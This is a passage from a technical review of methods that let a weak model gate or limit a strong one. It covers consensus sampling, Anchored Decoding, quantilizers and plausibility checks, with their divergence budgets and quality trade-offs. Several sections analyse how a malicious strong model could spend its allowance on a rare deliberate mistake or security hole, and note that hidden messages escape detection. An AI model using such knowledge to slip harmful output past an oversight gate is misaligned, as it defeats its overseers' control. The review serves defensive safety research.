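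One way to do this is to add slack, which Kalai and colleagues take from Vyas and colleagues. The gate multiplies its usual acceptance probability by 2ᴸ and caps the result at 1. With R tries, no answer can then be more than 2ᴸ × R times as likely as under the weak model. The table below compares two ways to use an allowance of 3 in the example when the strong model writes every proposal.

| Rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
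|---|---|---|---|
| Three tries without slack | 21.9% | 43.8% | 34.3% |
| One try with a slack factor of 3 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Neither rule makes any answer more than three times as likely as the weak model does. The gate with slack gives more right answers and fewer than half as many wrong ones, but it also abstains more often. Its 30% success rate exceeds the weak model's pass@3 of 27.1% because the pass@R cap applies only to a gate without slack. In general, if a system makes no answer more than M times as likely as the weak model does, its success rate is at most M × c.

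### The same limit in copyright and decision theory

Consensus sampling grew out of the copyright method of Vyas and colleagues, which limits a model's divergence from a "safe" model. They call a model that stays within that limit *near access-free*, because it behaves almost as if it had never had access to the protected work.

They also found a way to obtain safe models without checking every text by hand. They split the training data in two and train a model on each half, so if a protected work appears in only one half, one of the models was not trained on it. They then combine the two into a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. The combined model makes no answer more than 1/overlap times as likely as either original model does, which is the same limit as for the unlimited-retry gate.

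In their illustration, each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and the same ordinary text otherwise. The combined model outputs only the ordinary text. This loses nothing of value because the two models differ only in what they memorised. A strong and a weak model also differ in ability, and the gate suppresses a skill that only the strong model has just as it suppresses memorised text.

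#### A test on language models

Vyas and colleagues tested the method on pairs of small language models trained on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text. They combined the models token by token and measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The loss fell from 3.2 to 3.16 for two models with 350 million parameters each, and from 3.87 to 3.78 for two with 125 million. The average budget per token was 0.228 bits for the larger pair, about 7% of the entropy of the token distribution, and 0.508 bits for the smaller pair.

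Filtering did not reduce capability in this test, but the two models in each pair were equally capable, so neither had an advantage that filtering could remove. The budget also grows with the length of the text. At 0.228 bits per token, it reaches about 23 bits over 100 tokens, which would allow a text to become about seven million times as likely.

In *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found that the divergence rose roughly in proportion to the length of the text for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical abstracts. In a separate test on a small model trained on Stack Overflow posts, they found that a stricter threshold does not necessarily give a stronger guarantee, because the guaranteed budget equals the threshold plus log₂(1/acceptance rate), and extra rejections can cancel the benefit.

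#### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor derived a similar inequality while looking for a safer alternative to AI systems that always choose the highest-scoring action. Her *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction f. No action can then be more than 1/f times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/f times as high. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the examples of 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1%.

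In the two-answer example, the weak model could provide the base distribution and the strong model could rank the answers. If the ranking always puts right answers first, picking from the top 30% gives a right answer a third of the time, the same as unlimited retries. Picking from the top 10% always gives a right answer, which is better than the strong model does alone, but harm could also increase tenfold.

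A cleverer rule cannot avoid this trade-off. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed performance when the designer knows only the average hidden harm of the base distribution. The proof assumes that the score may overstate an action's true value by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the score can understate the true value without limit, quantilizers lose their guarantee.

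Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated games with misleading scores. They beat systems that simply maximised the score, but clearly outperformed plain imitation of human players in only one game.

### Limiting the average divergence

A divergence budget can instead cap the KL divergence, the average log density ratio. This restricts success through the *data-processing inequality*, which implies that sorting outputs into groups can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions. Sort all answers into correct and incorrect ones. If the weak model succeeds with probability c and the gated system with probability s, a budget of K nats requires

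s ln(s/c) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − c)) ≤ K

Raising success from one in a million to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.9 × ln(900,000) + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about 12.1 nats, over the whole answer. A cap on the largest log density ratio would have to be slightly higher, at least ln 900,000, or about 13.7 nats.

The average budget is much worse at preventing rare harms than a cap on the largest ratio. A safe model reproduces the 50-token passage from a novel with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. With an average budget of 12.1 nats, a system could recite the passage about 11% of the time if it otherwise wrote like the safe model. With a cap of 13.7 nats on the largest ratio, it could recite the passage with probability at most about 10⁻⁴⁴. Vyas and colleagues therefore add to their KL guarantee the condition that the log density ratio must nearly always be close to its average.

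#### Why a token-by-token gate may need more

A system reaches the minimum of 12.1 nats only if it differs from the weak model in nothing but how often its answers are correct. A strong model also differs in phrasing, layout and the order of its arguments. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so all these differences use up the budget.

In their C4 experiment, Vyas and colleagues also tried a second way to combine their two models, designed to keep the KL divergence low. The divergence averaged 0.058 bits per token for the larger pair, which would come to 29 bits over 500 tokens. Raising success from one in a million to 90% takes only 12.1 nats, or 17.5 bits. The two models were equally capable, so differences unrelated to ability could add more divergence than that rise in success requires.

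Dividing the budget evenly among tokens creates another problem. Suppose a 500-token solution depends on one token that the weak model gives a one-in-a-million probability. A cap of 0.1 nats per token allows 50 nats in total, but it can raise that token's probability only to about 1.2%. A method that limits the strong model token by token, such as Anchored Decoding, therefore needs a rule for where to allow large departures from the weak model, as well as a limit on the total.

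Smaller units can also let more ability through, because each unit gets a new set of tries. If a task has ten steps and the weak model gets each one right 25% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If the gate allows ten tries at every step, the cap on success is 94% per step and 56% for the whole task. However, the allowed increase in risk multiplies from step to step, reaching a factor of 10¹⁰ after ten steps. A gate on the whole answer would need to allow only about a 600,000-fold increase for the same 56% cap. MIRI similarly warns in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

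### Which tasks weak models can do eventually

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses the formula above, pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ, for a single problem. The formula can be far off when applied to an average over many problems. Suppose a weak model scores 1% on a benchmark. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, its pass@100 is 63.4%. If it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its pass@100 is still 1%.

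*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that applying the formula to an average success rate overestimates the result of repeated sampling whenever problems differ in difficulty. As the number of samples grows, the share of problems solved approaches the share that the model has any chance of solving. Progress towards this ceiling can be slow when there are many problems that the model rarely solves, because each halving of the remaining failures then multiplies the required number of samples by a fixed factor. The allowed increase in risk grows in proportion to R, so each further gain in ability requires giving up more safety than the last.

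Small models can nevertheless do well on some practical tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks and checked each outcome automatically.

| Model | Task set | One attempt | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, a frontier model | TBLITE | 72.8% | 92.0% |
| Tmax-9B, 9 billion parameters | TBLITE | 55.1% | 84.0% |

With R = 32, a gate with Tmax-9B as the weak model would have a cap of 84%, well above GLM-5.2's success rate in one attempt. On a second task set, TB2.1, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of tasks in 32 attempts, close to GLM-5.2's 62.3% in one. The cap would therefore remove little of GLM-5.2's ability on these tasks. But each attempt is a long series of commands, so the overlap is probably tiny and a real gate would fall far short of the cap. The tasks also come with automatic checks, which could select Tmax-9B's successful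 attempts without using GLM-5.2.

Repeated sampling helps less in some other settings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models trained by trial and error on maths. Taking more samples raised the share of problems solved from 39% to 97% in one case, but only from 7% to 30% in another.

Stronger models may also make better use of extra attempts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls faster with more samples for models trained with more computing power. The terminal tasks fit this pattern. On TBLITE, this measure fell by a factor of 3.8 for GLM-5.2 and 3.4 for Tmax-9B, although Tmax-9B gained more percentage points.

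The cap can be above zero even when every sampled answer from the weak model is wrong. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which draws 2,048 answers to each maths problem, cautions that successes missing from a sample may be rare rather than impossible. After 2,048 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence, so the cap at R = 100 could be as high as 14%.

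### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

The R-times bound covers the worst case, in which a malicious strong model uses its whole allowance for harm. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may be too pessimistic, because a malicious model without access to the safe models cannot easily find harmful outputs that the safe models would also be likely to produce. They therefore consider using a much larger allowance than the theory seems to justify. They compare this to differential privacy, which limits what a system reveals about individual people and often works well with looser settings than its worst-case guarantees would suggest.

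An experiment by Vyas and colleagues shows that a huge allowance can still block copying. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and trained an image generator on the result. They then filtered its output with a threshold of 500 bits. The filter passed 96.5% of the images, and none of 2,000 filtered images was a copy of either picture. A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ sounds like no protection at all, but they estimate that a safe model would produce one of these pictures exactly with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. (The estimate doesn't cover images that are merely similar.)

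None of this raises the cap on ability for a given allowance. The real harm may be lower than the bound, but the same inequality also limits the rate of correct answers, and that limit holds even if a malicious model knows nothing about the weak model.

The argument can justify a larger allowance, which raises the cap. If the weak model succeeds 1% of the time and R is 10, a slack factor of 8 raises the cap from 9.6% to 56.6%, but it also raises the limit on harm from 10 to 80 times the weak model's risk.

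Whether this is acceptable depends on how likely the weak model is to cause the harm compared with how likely it is to succeed. If the weak model succeeds with probability c, the system needs an allowance of at least s/c to succeed with probability s. If the weak model causes the harm with probability h, the guaranteed limit on the system's probability of harm can be no lower than s × h/c. Suppose again that the weak model succeeds once in a million attempts and the system should succeed 90% of the time. If the harm is a passage that the weak model would reproduce with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, the limit is 9 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If it is a security hole that the weak model writes by accident once in ten million attempts, the limit is 9%.

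Protection against the security hole would depend almost entirely on the strong model being unable to predict what the weak model would write. That assumption is doubtful if the weak model is public or if both models learned from much the same data.

Chen, Kairouz and colleagues object instead that it is "unnecessarily pessimistic" to limit the probability of every output when copyright law applies only to those that resemble a protected work. A gate that restricted only these outputs could let correct answers through freely. But it would need a way to recognise the dangerous outputs, and no test can do this for well-hidden messages.

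## What happens to quality when a small model limits a large one token by token?

On short texts, a small model can limit a large one token by token with little loss of quality. In the most detailed test so far, a 1.8-billion-parameter model removed nearly all of a 70-billion-parameter model's copying from novels, while the output kept 99% of the large model's lead over the small one in factual accuracy and 89% in fluency. However, the method blends the two models' probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting tokens, and the budget it needs is too large to provide a strong guarantee.

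### How Anchored Decoding works

He and colleagues designed Anchored Decoding for the copyright case, where the weak model has learned only from openly licensed text. Ideally, the system would draw whole answers from the distribution g that is closest to the strong model's while staying within a divergence budget K of the weak model's:

minimise KL(g‖p) subject to KL(g‖q) ≤ K

KL(g‖q) is the average of ln(g/q) over answers drawn from g. Solving this problem for whole answers would require searching over every possible text, so the method solves a smaller version at each token, with a separate budget for each.

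The small problem has an exact solution. Let λ be the penalty for moving away from the weak model. At the optimum, ln(g/p) + λ ln(g/q) has the same value for every token in the vocabulary, and rearranging gives a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

g(x) = p(x)^β × q(x)^(1−β) / Z, with β = 1/(1 + λ)

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1 the system samples the token from the strong model alone, and at β = 0 from the weak model alone. If the strong model's distribution fits within the token's budget, the system uses it unchanged. Otherwise, a quick numerical search finds the β that uses up the budget exactly.

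Suppose the next word should be a name. The strong model gives the right name a probability of 95% and the weak model gives it 1%, and both give the remaining probability to the same wrong name. The strong model's divergence from the weak one is about 4.2 nats. With a budget of 2 nats, β is about 0.65 and the blend gives the right name 58% of the time.

The divergences at each token add up, so the whole answer's divergence is at most K if the token budgets sum to at most K. This satisfies the KL version of near access-freeness.

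#### Saving budget and starting in debt

Two models agree on most tokens and differ sharply on a few, so a fixed cap per token would waste budget on the easy ones. Anchored Decoding carries unspent budget forward. If k is the basic allowance per token, then

budget for token t = max(0, t × k − divergence spent so far − prefix debt)

Carrying unused allowance forward helps with the earlier 500-token solution that depends on one token the weak model gives a one-in-a-million probability. At 0.1 nats per token, 140 tokens of complete agreement would build up 14 nats, enough for the strong model to choose that token almost freely. The same token would still be nearly impossible at the start of the answer, because the system can't use allowance from later tokens.

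The prefix debt reduces the budget at the start of the output when the prompt looks memorised. For each token of the prompt, the system computes the log density ratio between the two models, and the debt is the average of the five largest positive values. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt because the strong model predicts its words far better than the weak one does. If the debt is 8 nats and k is 2, the budget is zero for the first four tokens, so the weak model writes them alone.

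The debt matters because most of the copied passages that He and colleagues recorded began near the start of the continuation. They also compared the models' divergence on protected novels, recent Reddit stories and biographies, using 180 prompts of each kind, and found that extreme values were most common for the novels. However, a large divergence can also mean that the strong model knows an obscure fact, and the method cannot distinguish this from copying.

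#### Models with different tokenizers

When the two models split text into tokens differently, a second version of the method works on bytes, the 256 units that computers use to store text. It uses an existing tool, ByteSampler, to compute the exact distribution of the next byte by adding up a model's probabilities over every way of splitting the text so far into tokens. An English token is about four bytes long, so an allowance of 2 nats per byte amounts to roughly 8 nats per token.

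### How much quality survives

He et al. paired each of three strong models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with each of two weak ones (TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B). Answers were limited to 200 tokens or 800 bytes, and k ranged from 0.1 to 20. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer, so the other five pairs used the byte version.

To test copying, the researchers gave the models passages from 16 protected novels and compared the continuations with the originals on six measures, such as the longest run of identical words. They calculated how much of the gap in copying between the strong and weak models each method closed. GPT-4.1 mini rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. To test factuality, the researchers had the models write biographies of 183 people, and GPT-4.1 mini checked each claim against search results. The factuality score is the share of claims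 that the results supported, so a biography doesn't score higher just for containing more facts.

With TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, the best scores among settings that closed at least 75% of the copying gap were 0.53 for factuality and 4.02 for fluency. TinyComma alone scored 0.09 and 3.02, and Llama alone 0.52 and 4.04. The blend therefore kept about 103% of the gap in factuality and 98% of the gap in fluency. (The excess over 100% is within the variation between runs.)

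Those scores come from an allowance of 5 nats per token. Smaller allowances suppress more copying at a modest cost in quality:

| Allowance per token, nats | Factuality | Share of gap kept | Fluency | Share of gap kept | Copying gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 35% | 3.52 | 48% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 78% | 3.77 | 74% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 91% | 3.86 | 82% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 99% | 3.93 | 89% | 98% |
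| 3 | 0.53 | 102% | 4.01 | 97% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 103% | 4.02 | 98% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 104% | 4.02 | 98% | 55% |
| 15 | 0.54 | 104% | 4.02 | 98% | 10% |

A biography of the South Korean singer IU shows the effect of raising the allowance. On its own, TinyComma described IU as an American man who belonged to the Black Eyed Peas. At 0.5 nats per token, the text described a woman born in Los Angeles, and at 1 nat, a South Korean woman born in Seoul. At 2 nats, the text was the same as Llama's.

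With Comma 7B as the weak model, the blend scored 0.52 in factuality and 4.23 in fluency, compared with 0.16 and 4.06 for Comma alone and 0.52 and 4.29 for Llama. The blend kept all of Llama's advantage in factuality and about 73% of its advantage in fluency. The fluency percentage means little, because the two models differ by only 0.23 points and scores varied by nearly 0.1 between runs. With a slightly larger allowance, the blend kept 90% of the fluency advantage and still closed 77% of the copying gap. The other two strong models gave similar results with TinyComma, keeping at least 98% of their advantage in factuality and 93% in fluency.

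#### Other tasks

He and colleagues also ran a small check on other tasks with TinyComma and Llama at 1.5 nats per token. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, TinyComma solved 1.8%, Llama 50.6% and the blend 48.8%, so the blend closed 96% of the gap between the two models. On a test of common misconceptions, the blend scored within half a percentage point of Llama. It did worse at summarising news articles, closing 73% of the gap in word overlap with reference summaries.

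Under the pass@R cap, a strict gate on whole answers would need at least 37 tries to match the programming result, an increase in success from 1.8% to 48.8%. The blend needs only one try because its divergence budget is far larger than the task requires. The increase takes a divergence of at least 1.3 nats over the whole answer, while a 100-token program has a budget of 150 nats.

### What such a large budget guarantees

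An allowance of 5 nats per token comes to 1,000 nats over 200 tokens. Suppose again that the weak model gives each token of a novel a probability of one in ten. Reciting 200 tokens of the novel with certainty then takes a divergence of 460 nats, less than half the allowance. Even at 2 nats per token, the system could leave its allowance unused for 27 tokens of ordinary text and then recite the novel for the remaining 173 without breaking its guarantee.

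In practice it rarely did so, probably because the strong model drifts away from a memorised passage once a few of its words change. One of the prompts was the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch*. At 10 nats per token, the system wrote a new scene about skating in Venice. At 15 nats, it copied the next line of the book word for word, as Llama did alone. Averaged over all the novels, the system closed 55% of the copying gap at 10 nats but only 10% at 15 nats, probably because an allowance of 15 nats covers the prefix debt at the first token, so nothing disturbs the recitation.

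How well this limit protects against harm depends on the kind of harm. Copying a page requires hundreds of specific tokens in a row, and changing a few of them can stop it, but a security hole may require only one. If the weak model gives the faulty token a probability of 5%, the strong model needs about 3 nats to write it with certainty, and at 2 nats per token it can accumulate that much in two tokens. An allowance that lets the strong model write rare names and dates also lets it make a rare, deliberate mistake.

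### Blending compared with filtering

Unlike a filter, Anchored Decoding samples each token from a new distribution that usually differs from both models' distributions. To test whether this blending was necessary, He and colleagues replaced it with a switch. Each token is sampled from the strong model if that model's full divergence from the weak model fits within the current budget, and from the weak model otherwise. The saving rule and the prefix debt stay the same.

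The switch is closer to a gate than the blend is, although it compares the two distributions before drawing a token instead of judging a token already drawn. It gave a strictly worse trade-off between copying and quality. (The researchers plotted this result without giving figures.)

The example with the name suggests why. The strong model's divergence is 4.2 nats and the budget is 2, so the switch samples the token from the weak model, which gives the right name 1% of the time. The blend gives it 58% of the time. The switch is most likely to exclude the strong model at the tokens where the two models differ most, which is also where the strong model's extra knowledge matters most. A wrong name can also make the later text worse, because the strong model has to continue from it.

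#### A version that is equivalent to a filter

Another variant limits the largest density ratio at each token instead of the average log ratio. Its solution is

g(x) = min(c × p(x), eᵏ × q(x))

where k is now the budget for this token and c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A likelihood gate can produce exactly this distribution. The strong model proposes a token, the gate accepts it with probability min(1, eᵏq/(cp)), and the strong model retries until a token passes. This is the gate with slack from the previous section, applied to single tokens without a retry limit. Its acceptance rate is 1/c.

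With a budget of 2 nats, this gate can raise the probability of the right name to at most e² (about 7.4) times the weak model's, or 7.4%. It would also accept only about one proposal in 19. In the tests, the variant had a better trade-off than the ordinary blend for fluency but a worse one for factuality, probably because fluent prose seldom needs a token to which the weak model assigns a very low probability, while facts often do.

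This result is encouraging for filtering in the strict sense because it suggests that accepting and rejecting tokens can preserve fluency as well as blending does. But the gate needs slack, because without it k is 0, the formula reduces to g = q, and the output has exactly the weak model's quality.

#### Other ways to spend the budget

The researchers also tried three simpler schedules. In one, the weak model wrote the opening and the strong model wrote the rest. In another, the strong model wrote until it used up the budget, and the weak model finished the text. The third kept a fixed cap for every token. All three had worse trade-offs than saving unused budget. Removing the prefix debt also made the results slightly worse.

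### Two earlier methods

#### CP-Fuse

*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) introduced CP-Fuse, which combines two models trained on separate data. At each token, it chooses the distribution that minimises the larger of the two models' accumulated divergences. If the text so far is more likely under one model, CP-Fuse gives the other more weight in choosing the next token. The finished text is therefore about equally likely under both, so a passage that only one model has memorised rarely appears.

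This works well for two equally capable models, but it removes much of the advantage of a stronger one. If a text must be about equally likely under both models, it can't be an answer that only the strong model would give, because such answers have a high density ratio. In tests by He and colleagues, CP-Fuse kept 24% of Llama's advantage over TinyComma in factuality and 19% in fluency. With Comma 7B, CP-Fuse was less fluent than Comma alone.

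#### TokenSwap

TokenSwap, the method in *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLMs* (Prashant, Ponkshe and Salimi, 2025), uses the weak model only for 110 common words, such as "the", "of", "because" and "was". The strong model determines the total probability that the next token is one of these words, and the weak model divides that total among them. All other tokens keep the strong model's probabilities.

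About 23% of the tokens in ordinary text are on the list, so the weak model has about 23 chances to interrupt the copying of a memorised 100-token passage. With DistilGPT-2, which has fewer than 100 million parameters, as the weak model and the openly available Pythia 6.9B as the strong one, TokenSwap cut exact copying of known memorised passages from 65% to 6%.

Quality fell only slightly. With Llama 3 8B as the strong model, the average loss on web text rose from 2.38 to 2.52. Accuracy on six multiple-choice tests changed by less than one percentage point, but this is weak evidence because multiple-choice answers seldom depend on choosing between "in" and "on". The tests may also have been small, since every reported score is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each test had only 128 questions.

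Prashant and colleagues also showed how much CP-Fuse depends on separate training data. They trained models on a small set of stories until one model repeated 83% of them exactly. Using CP-Fuse to combine two models trained on separate halves eliminated exact copies. When the two training sets overlapped, CP-Fuse still copied 49% of the stories.

#### Scores side by side

These are the best scores with Llama 3.1 70B among settings that closed at least 75% of the copying gap, with each model's own scores for comparison:

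| Method | Factuality, 1.8B weak model | Fluency, 1.8B weak model | Factuality, 7B weak model | Fluency, 7B weak model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 0.09 | 3.02 | 0.16 | 4.06 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 0.23 | 3.75 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 3.90 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 0.52 | 4.23 |
| Strong model alone | 0.52 | 4.04 | 0.52 | 4.29 |

The comparison somewhat favours Anchored Decoding, because its budget can be adjusted to stop close to the 75% threshold. With the 1.8B model, TokenSwap closed 93% of the copying gap and CP-Fuse closed 97%. But Anchored Decoding still does better at similar levels of copying. With a budget of 3 nats per token, it closed 94% of the gap and scored 0.53 and 4.01.

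TokenSwap never alters names, numbers or most program code. This explains why it preserves so much of the large model's ability, but it also means that TokenSwap defends only against recitation and can let through a false claim or a security hole.

### The extra time

Anchored Decoding runs both models at every token. Adding TinyComma to Llama 3.1 70B increases the arithmetic by only 2.6%, the ratio of the two models' sizes. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, because the system must also move and combine the two sets of probabilities. The first token took 196 milliseconds instead of 181. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap both took about 1.3 times as long as Llama alone.

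The byte version was 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce the first byte. Most of that delay came from computing the prefix debt byte by byte. Without the debt, the first byte took 0.19 seconds and generation was 1.2 times slower. He et al. attribute part of the remaining slowdown to unoptimised code.

A strict gate that rejects tokens wouldn't necessarily take longer per token. Once both models have computed their distributions, drawing another token from the same distribution takes almost no extra time. Retries are slow when they discard a longer stretch of text.

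### Longer and harder work

The main tests used base models, which continue a text without training in following instructions, to write short biographies and pages of fiction. A test with the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 70B instead of the base model showed a similar trade-off, and in another test the method also worked on news articles. None of the tests involved long reasoning or work as an agent, where one bad choice can ruin hours of progress.

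A strong model that reasons for 10,000 tokens at 2 nats per token has a total budget of 20,000 nats, so after a long stretch of agreement the weak model would hardly restrict it. This would preserve the strong model's ability but leave almost no guarantee. Early choices, such as which approach to take, would face much tighter limits than later ones.

Rare knowledge may also be lost. When He and colleagues sorted the biographies by how well known their subjects were, accuracy recovered quickly for famous people as the budget grew and more slowly for obscure ones. Part of this difference arose because Llama itself made more mistakes about obscure people. But specialised work may depend on many obscure facts, and a small model trained on limited data will assign low probability to most of them.

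### Gating whole answers without abstaining

A token-by-token method never has to abstain, because at worst the weak model writes the next token. Consensus sampling, which accepts or rejects whole answers, sometimes abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and proposed Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always answers.

The new method runs the same R rounds and assumes that s of the n models are safe. If the gate rejects every candidate, the method still returns one of them. It keeps up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, then returns the one with the largest total probability under the n − s models that rate it highest.

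Cui and colleagues tested both methods in simulations with a minority of unsafe models. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three small Qwen models and altered those probabilities to create the unsafe models.

| | Consensus sampling | Reliable Consensus Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Latency (no unit given) | 22.6 | 24.3 |

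Never abstaining took about 7% more time. The improvement in the second row is less impressive than it looks, because the measure counts every abstention as a failure. About 72% of the answers that consensus sampling returned came from a safe model. The measure also records only which model wrote an answer, not whether the answer was correct or useful, so the simulations cannot show how much of its ability a strong model keeps.

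The new method also gives up much of the original guarantee. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the safe models, plus the chance of reaching the fallback times the risk that the fallback's answer is harmful. Cui and colleagues argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. But the fallback begins exactly when consensus sampling would abstain, so it presumably supplied about 72% of the answers in these simulations.

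In the earlier example, the strong model is right 80% of the time and the weak model 10%. With three tries and s = 1, adding the fallback to consensus sampling raises right answers from 21.9% to 26.2% and wrong ones from 43.8% to 73.8%. The fallback returns the wrong answer unless all three rejected candidates were right, because the wrong answer has the higher acceptance probability.

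## How much accuracy is lost when the weak model only checks plausibility?

A strong model loses very little accuracy when a weak model only checks that its text is plausible. In the most direct test, a 32-billion-parameter model's average score stayed within 0.3 points of its unchecked score when a 7-billion-parameter model checked its tokens. But that check was designed for speed, and the small model could not block anything the large one would have written on its own. A plausibility check that could block text might also preserve most of the strong model's ability, but it would give almost no guarantee against harm.

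### Accepting any token that is likely enough

Under the standard accept rule, min(1, q/p), a token is more likely to be rejected the higher the strong model's probability for it (p) is relative to the weak model's (q). Relaxed rules drop this comparison. The simplest accepts any token to which the weak model gives at least some minimum probability ε. Others accept any of the weak model's m most likely tokens, or lower the minimum where the weak model is uncertain. Sharma shows that many such rules amount to a cut-off on the checking model's probability.

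Suppose the strong model tries again after each rejection until a token passes. The output distribution is then

g(x) = p(x)/p(A) if q(x) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

where A is the set of tokens that meet the floor and p(A) is the total probability the strong model gives them. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) derives this formula for the usual arrangement, in which a small model drafts and a large one checks. There it is bad news, because the text follows the small model's preferences. With the roles reversed, the strong model's preferences survive among all the tokens that the weak model finds plausible.

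The drawback is that accuracy can drop abruptly when the floor rises above the probability the weak model gives the right answer. In the earlier example with two names, the strong model gives the right one a probability of 95% and the weak model gives it 1%. With a floor of 0.5%, both names pass and the output is right 95% of the time, but with a floor of 2%, only the wrong name passes, so the output is always wrong.

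### ProVe: a small model checks a large one

*ProVe* tested a relaxed rule with a small model checking the output of a large one, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned the large model to predict the next 16 tokens in one pass. The first prediction is the model's ordinary next token. Later predictions are less reliable because the model makes them before the tokens in between are chosen.

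A Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters then computes the probability of each token in the block given the tokens before it. The token's score is this probability multiplied by the large model's confidence in the token. The system keeps tokens from left to right until one scores below a threshold θ. It then discards the rest of the block, and the large model proposes a new one from that point. The system accepts the first token of every block without checking it.

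The researchers used greedy decoding on six benchmarks and compared the scores with those of the same 32B model writing one token at a time. These are the changes in percentage points with off-the-shelf checkers:

| Benchmark | 32B model alone | 7B checker, θ = 0.05 | 3B checker, θ = 0.10 | 3B checker, θ = 0.01 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.3 | +2.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 | ±5.9 |
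| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.5 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −3.0 | ±1.7 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 36.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.1 | ±4.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 84.0 | −1.3 | −2.2 | −3.6 | ±0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 60.1 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −3.3 | ±0.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | −1.8 | −2.2 | −2.6 | ±3.2 |
| Average | 72.6 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.6 | |
| Relative speed | 1 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.72 | |

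The average for the 7B checker somewhat understates the loss because it includes a 2.4-point gain on HumanEval. That gain is well within the margin of error, since HumanEval has only 164 problems. Without HumanEval, the average loss would be about 0.7 points. The clearest evidence comes from BBH and MMLU-Pro, which have thousands of questions each. On both, the 3B checker lost more than the margin of error at every threshold, and the losses grew as the threshold fell.

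Training the 32B model to guess blocks lowered its ordinary average score by about 0.6 points before any checking began, a loss the table doesn't include. *ProVe* also gives no scores for the small models on their own, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between the weak and strong models is kept.

The researchers also tried Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length, with a checker of 0.6 billion parameters. At θ = 0.10, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems. Lowering θ to 0.05 raised the loss on MATH-500 to 3.8 points but increased the speed-up only from 3.16 to 3.39 times.

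#### What the check costs

If one pass of the small model takes ρ times as long as one pass of the large model, then

time per block = 1 + ρ, and speed-up = (tokens kept per block)/(1 + ρ)

For the 3B checker, ρ was 0.34. On a sample of GSM8K problems at θ = 0.10, the system kept 4.13 tokens per block, which would give a speed-up of 3.1 times. The measured speed-up was 2.5 times, because the formula leaves out scheduling and the extra work of processing a whole block. In ordinary speculative decoding, the same small model would have to run once for each token it drafted, so drafting five tokens would take 1 + 5ρ, or 2.7.

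The 7B checker was hardly slower, with a ρ of 0.40, because nearly half the time for each check was fixed overhead. A better checker can therefore add little time. But the speed-up shrinks when a server handles many requests at once. With the 3B checker at the loosest threshold, it fell from 3.3 times for a single request to 1.3 times for 32 requests.

The large model can also check its own block in a second pass, replacing the first token that differs from its ordinary choice. This reproduces its normal output and was 2.54 times as fast as writing one token at a time. A small checker has little speed advantage over this method. Among the off-the-shelf ones, only the 3B model at the loosest threshold was faster, and it lost 2.6 points.

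#### Why a small model can do this job

Guessing several tokens at once produces mistakes that are easy to spot. Suppose the large model gives a 40% probability to a sentence continuing with "Los Angeles", 30% to "New York" and 20% to "New Orleans". The most likely first word is "New", at 50%, and the most likely second word is "Angeles", at 40%, so guessing both words at once gives "New Angeles". A small model that reads "New" first will give "Angeles" a very low probability, even if it has much less information about cities than the large model does.

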